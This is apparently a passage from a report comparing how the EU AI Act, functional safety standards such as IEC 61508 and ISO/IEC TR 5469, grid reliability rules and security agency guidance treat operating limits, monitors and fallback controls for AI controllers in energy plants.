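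CISA and its partners want owners to set thresholds for safe behaviour and decide in advance when control will return to a system without AI. Owners should also be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and their emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace a failed AI. These measures amount to the monitor and fallback controller of run-time assurance. The advice does not cover how to calculate the thresholds, or how to show that the fallback can recover from the state in which it takes over.

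Some of the advice is hard to reconcile with fast or remote control. The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, but no operator could approve each command from a plasma controller that reacts in milliseconds. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI permanent access to that network, which works for an AI that predicts maintenance needs. But Google's cooling controller runs in the cloud and sends commands back every five minutes, so a similar design at a power plant would need a tightly controlled inbound connection.

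### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act is binding law throughout the EU. It places duties on *providers*, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and on *deployers*, which use them. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that these systems include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water.

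The classification therefore depends on what a safety component is. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's preamble, AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation does not have a safety function.

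An AI that sheds load to stop a grid from collapsing would have a safety function, as would a neural network that estimates a battery's core temperature in order to disconnect it. An AI that only saves fuel would not, but it could still meet the definition if its failure would endanger people. The definition does not specify whether to assume that other safeguards are working when judging that danger. If they are assumed to work, an independent protection system could keep a fuel-saving AI out of the high-risk class. Otherwise, almost any AI that controls a hot pressure vessel could be classed as high-risk.

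A learned monitor that protects a plant may have to meet the Act's strict duties even when the learned controller it checks does not. A filter that only applies formulas written by engineers would generally fall outside the Act because it does not meet the Act's definition of an AI system. Owners therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the filter simple.

The European Commission published draft guidance on classification in May 2026, before the new definition. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the route into the high-risk class for infrastructure as narrow, because a system must meet several conditions at once. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act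 authoritatively.

### Duties and dates under the Act

Several of the Act's articles on high-risk systems are relevant to operating limits. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. The system must be resilient to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The instructions must describe the system's limitations and the conditions that could make it unsafe. The deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a risk.

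The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, override its outputs and stop it in a safe state. A stop button for an AI that controls reactive power at a solar park might not meet that duty if it freezes the last command or returns the park to a fixed ratio, since either could make a voltage rise worse. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

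The 2026 amendment postponed these duties. The dates now depend on where the AI safety component is:

| Safety component in | Rules that apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of electricity, gas or heating | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Pressure equipment or a gas appliance that needs third-party assessment | AI Act and the product's own safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, such as many turbines | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements that the Commission must add | By 2 August 2028 |

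Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the amendment's preamble, the supplier can also keep selling new units of the same type and model. The preamble does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, a network that its owner retrains every day, as Luo and colleagues did, could lose its exemption at the first update instead of keeping it for years.

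Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the machinery change leaves safeguards unsettled until August 2028, because the standards manufacturers may use in the meantime can't replace legal protections. The objection is fair for AI-specific requirements, but the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, prohibits control systems with self-evolving behaviour from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment, and learning may not change settings in ways that could create a hazard. These are the European rules that come closest to requiring a boundary around a learning controller.

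Companies that want to comply early lack most of the technical detail. A provider that meets a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially referenced, is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. That standard covers how a company works, so meeting it does not show whether a particular filter is adequate.

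### Functional safety standards

Engineers design most electronic protection systems to IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it, such as IEC 61511 for the process industry. IEC 61508 is voluntary unless a law, licence or contract requires it, but regulators and customers often expect companies to follow it. It ranks safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that acts rarely may fail between one time in 100 and one time in ten when needed, and both limits fall by a factor of ten with each higher level. The vessel's protection system, which fails one time in 100, is at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

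The 2010 edition barely covers AI. A table of software techniques lists artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The entry covers only this use of AI, and designers can still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it. The larger obstacle for a neural network is that, under the standard, engineers are expected to trace each requirement through the design to code they can review, and a network's weights do not correspond to separate requirements.

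The standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed this in 2024 with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that informs engineers but contains no requirements. It separates uses of AI by their connection to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A neural network that trips a battery |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't make decisions automatically | A diagnostic tool that warns staff of a drifting trip sensor |
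| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, whose resulting function can (B1) or can't (B2) decide automatically | A network that proposes a barrier function for engineers to verify |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the protection system has to act |
| D | Separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function | Software that drafts monthly reports |

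Most AI controllers in energy plants with separate protection would be at level C. At that level, the owner has to show how often the AI causes upsets and that it can't interfere with the protection system. Replacing a formula in the monitor with a neural network could move part of the design to A1, even though the AI that runs the plant is unchanged.

The technical report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but other methods can provide the necessary evidence. For Class III, no such methods are known. A small neural network might qualify for Class II in a particular use if a program can bound its outputs. A language model with billions of parameters would probably be in Class III if it made safety decisions.

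ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn this framework into requirements with guidance and examples. IEC has also been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508. Both were still drafts in 2025. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC thought AI-specific standards for the nuclear industry were unlikely to be available soon, and recommended starting with existing nuclear standards and then analyzing the gaps.

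### Grid rules

The mandatory reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) bind grid operators, generator owners and others in the US and much of Canada. The standards apply to the result, so an operator is responsible for an overload whether a person or a program caused it. If exceeding a limit could cause cascading outages, operators must not exceed it for longer than a set time, which can be at most 30 minutes. The standards also require certified people in the control-room positions responsible for reliability, so an AI could assist them or act under their authority but could not hold those positions.

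EU Regulation 2017/1485 requires each transmission system operator to define security limits for its grid, including voltage and current limits, and to use simulations to check whether the grid would stay within them after the outages on its contingency list. This makes the N−1 rule a legal requirement. An AI that switches lines must follow that rule, but the regulation does not cover how to test a learned controller.

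Complying with such limits does not guarantee an adequate margin. Before the Iberian blackout, an AI that kept the Spanish grid at 434 kV would have stayed within the legal limit, but only 1 kV below the voltage at which some generators were allowed to disconnect.

China also regulates the grid more than the AI. Its mandatory standard GB 38755-2019 sets stability requirements, including the N−1 rule. Government cybersecurity rules require power companies to isolate control networks from office networks, which makes it difficult for an AI in an ordinary cloud service to send commands to a power station. In September 2025, the government issued a plan to speed up the use of AI in energy, including grids and power plants, but the plan is industrial policy and does not set operating limits for a controller.

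### Where the instruments agree and conflict

The nuclear regulators, Adelard and the security agencies all favour conventional equipment that can limit or replace the AI. The three nuclear regulators judge an AI system's risk starting from the consequences of failure and the AI's autonomy, while the EU's definition gives a large role to the provider's intended purpose. Describing a controller as a fuel optimiser would therefore help a supplier only under the EU's test.

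The documents also differ on AI in protection systems. Adelard's possible applications from the limited-control stage onward include an AI that trips a plant, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. The nuclear regulators recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which for a temperature limit is a thermostat. An AI trip makes more sense for a condition no simple instrument can detect, such as an approaching plasma instability.

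The more practical difference for an owner is who examines the limits before the AI takes control:

| Instrument | Force | Who works out the limits | Who checks them beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor licence | Binding | The owner | The NRC |
| UK nuclear site licence | Binding | The operator | ONR, where it chooses to |
| EU AI Act, for energy supply | Binding | Mainly the AI's provider | The provider itself |
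| NERC standards | Binding | Grid operators and planners | Mostly the operators themselves, with later audits |
| IEC 61508 | Usually voluntary | The designer, from a hazard analysis | An assessor, with more independence at higher SILs |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | The owner | Nobody, unless the owner arranges it |

None of these rules and standards explicitly requires a controlled invariant set. The US reactor rule comes close because it requires automatic protection to correct a problem before the plant reaches a safety limit. The N−1 rule also covers possible future states, but only those that follow outages on a list.

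Elsewhere, an owner could write "the vessel must stay below 600 °C" and install a filter that enforces it one step ahead. This is nominally a hard limit, but the filter can still act too late if the cooling takes too long to work. A good assessor would check for this, but the AI Act lets the provider of an AI for energy supply assess its own system, and nobody has to check a plant against CISA's advice. In those cases, the owner should pay for an independent review of the safe set before giving the AI control.
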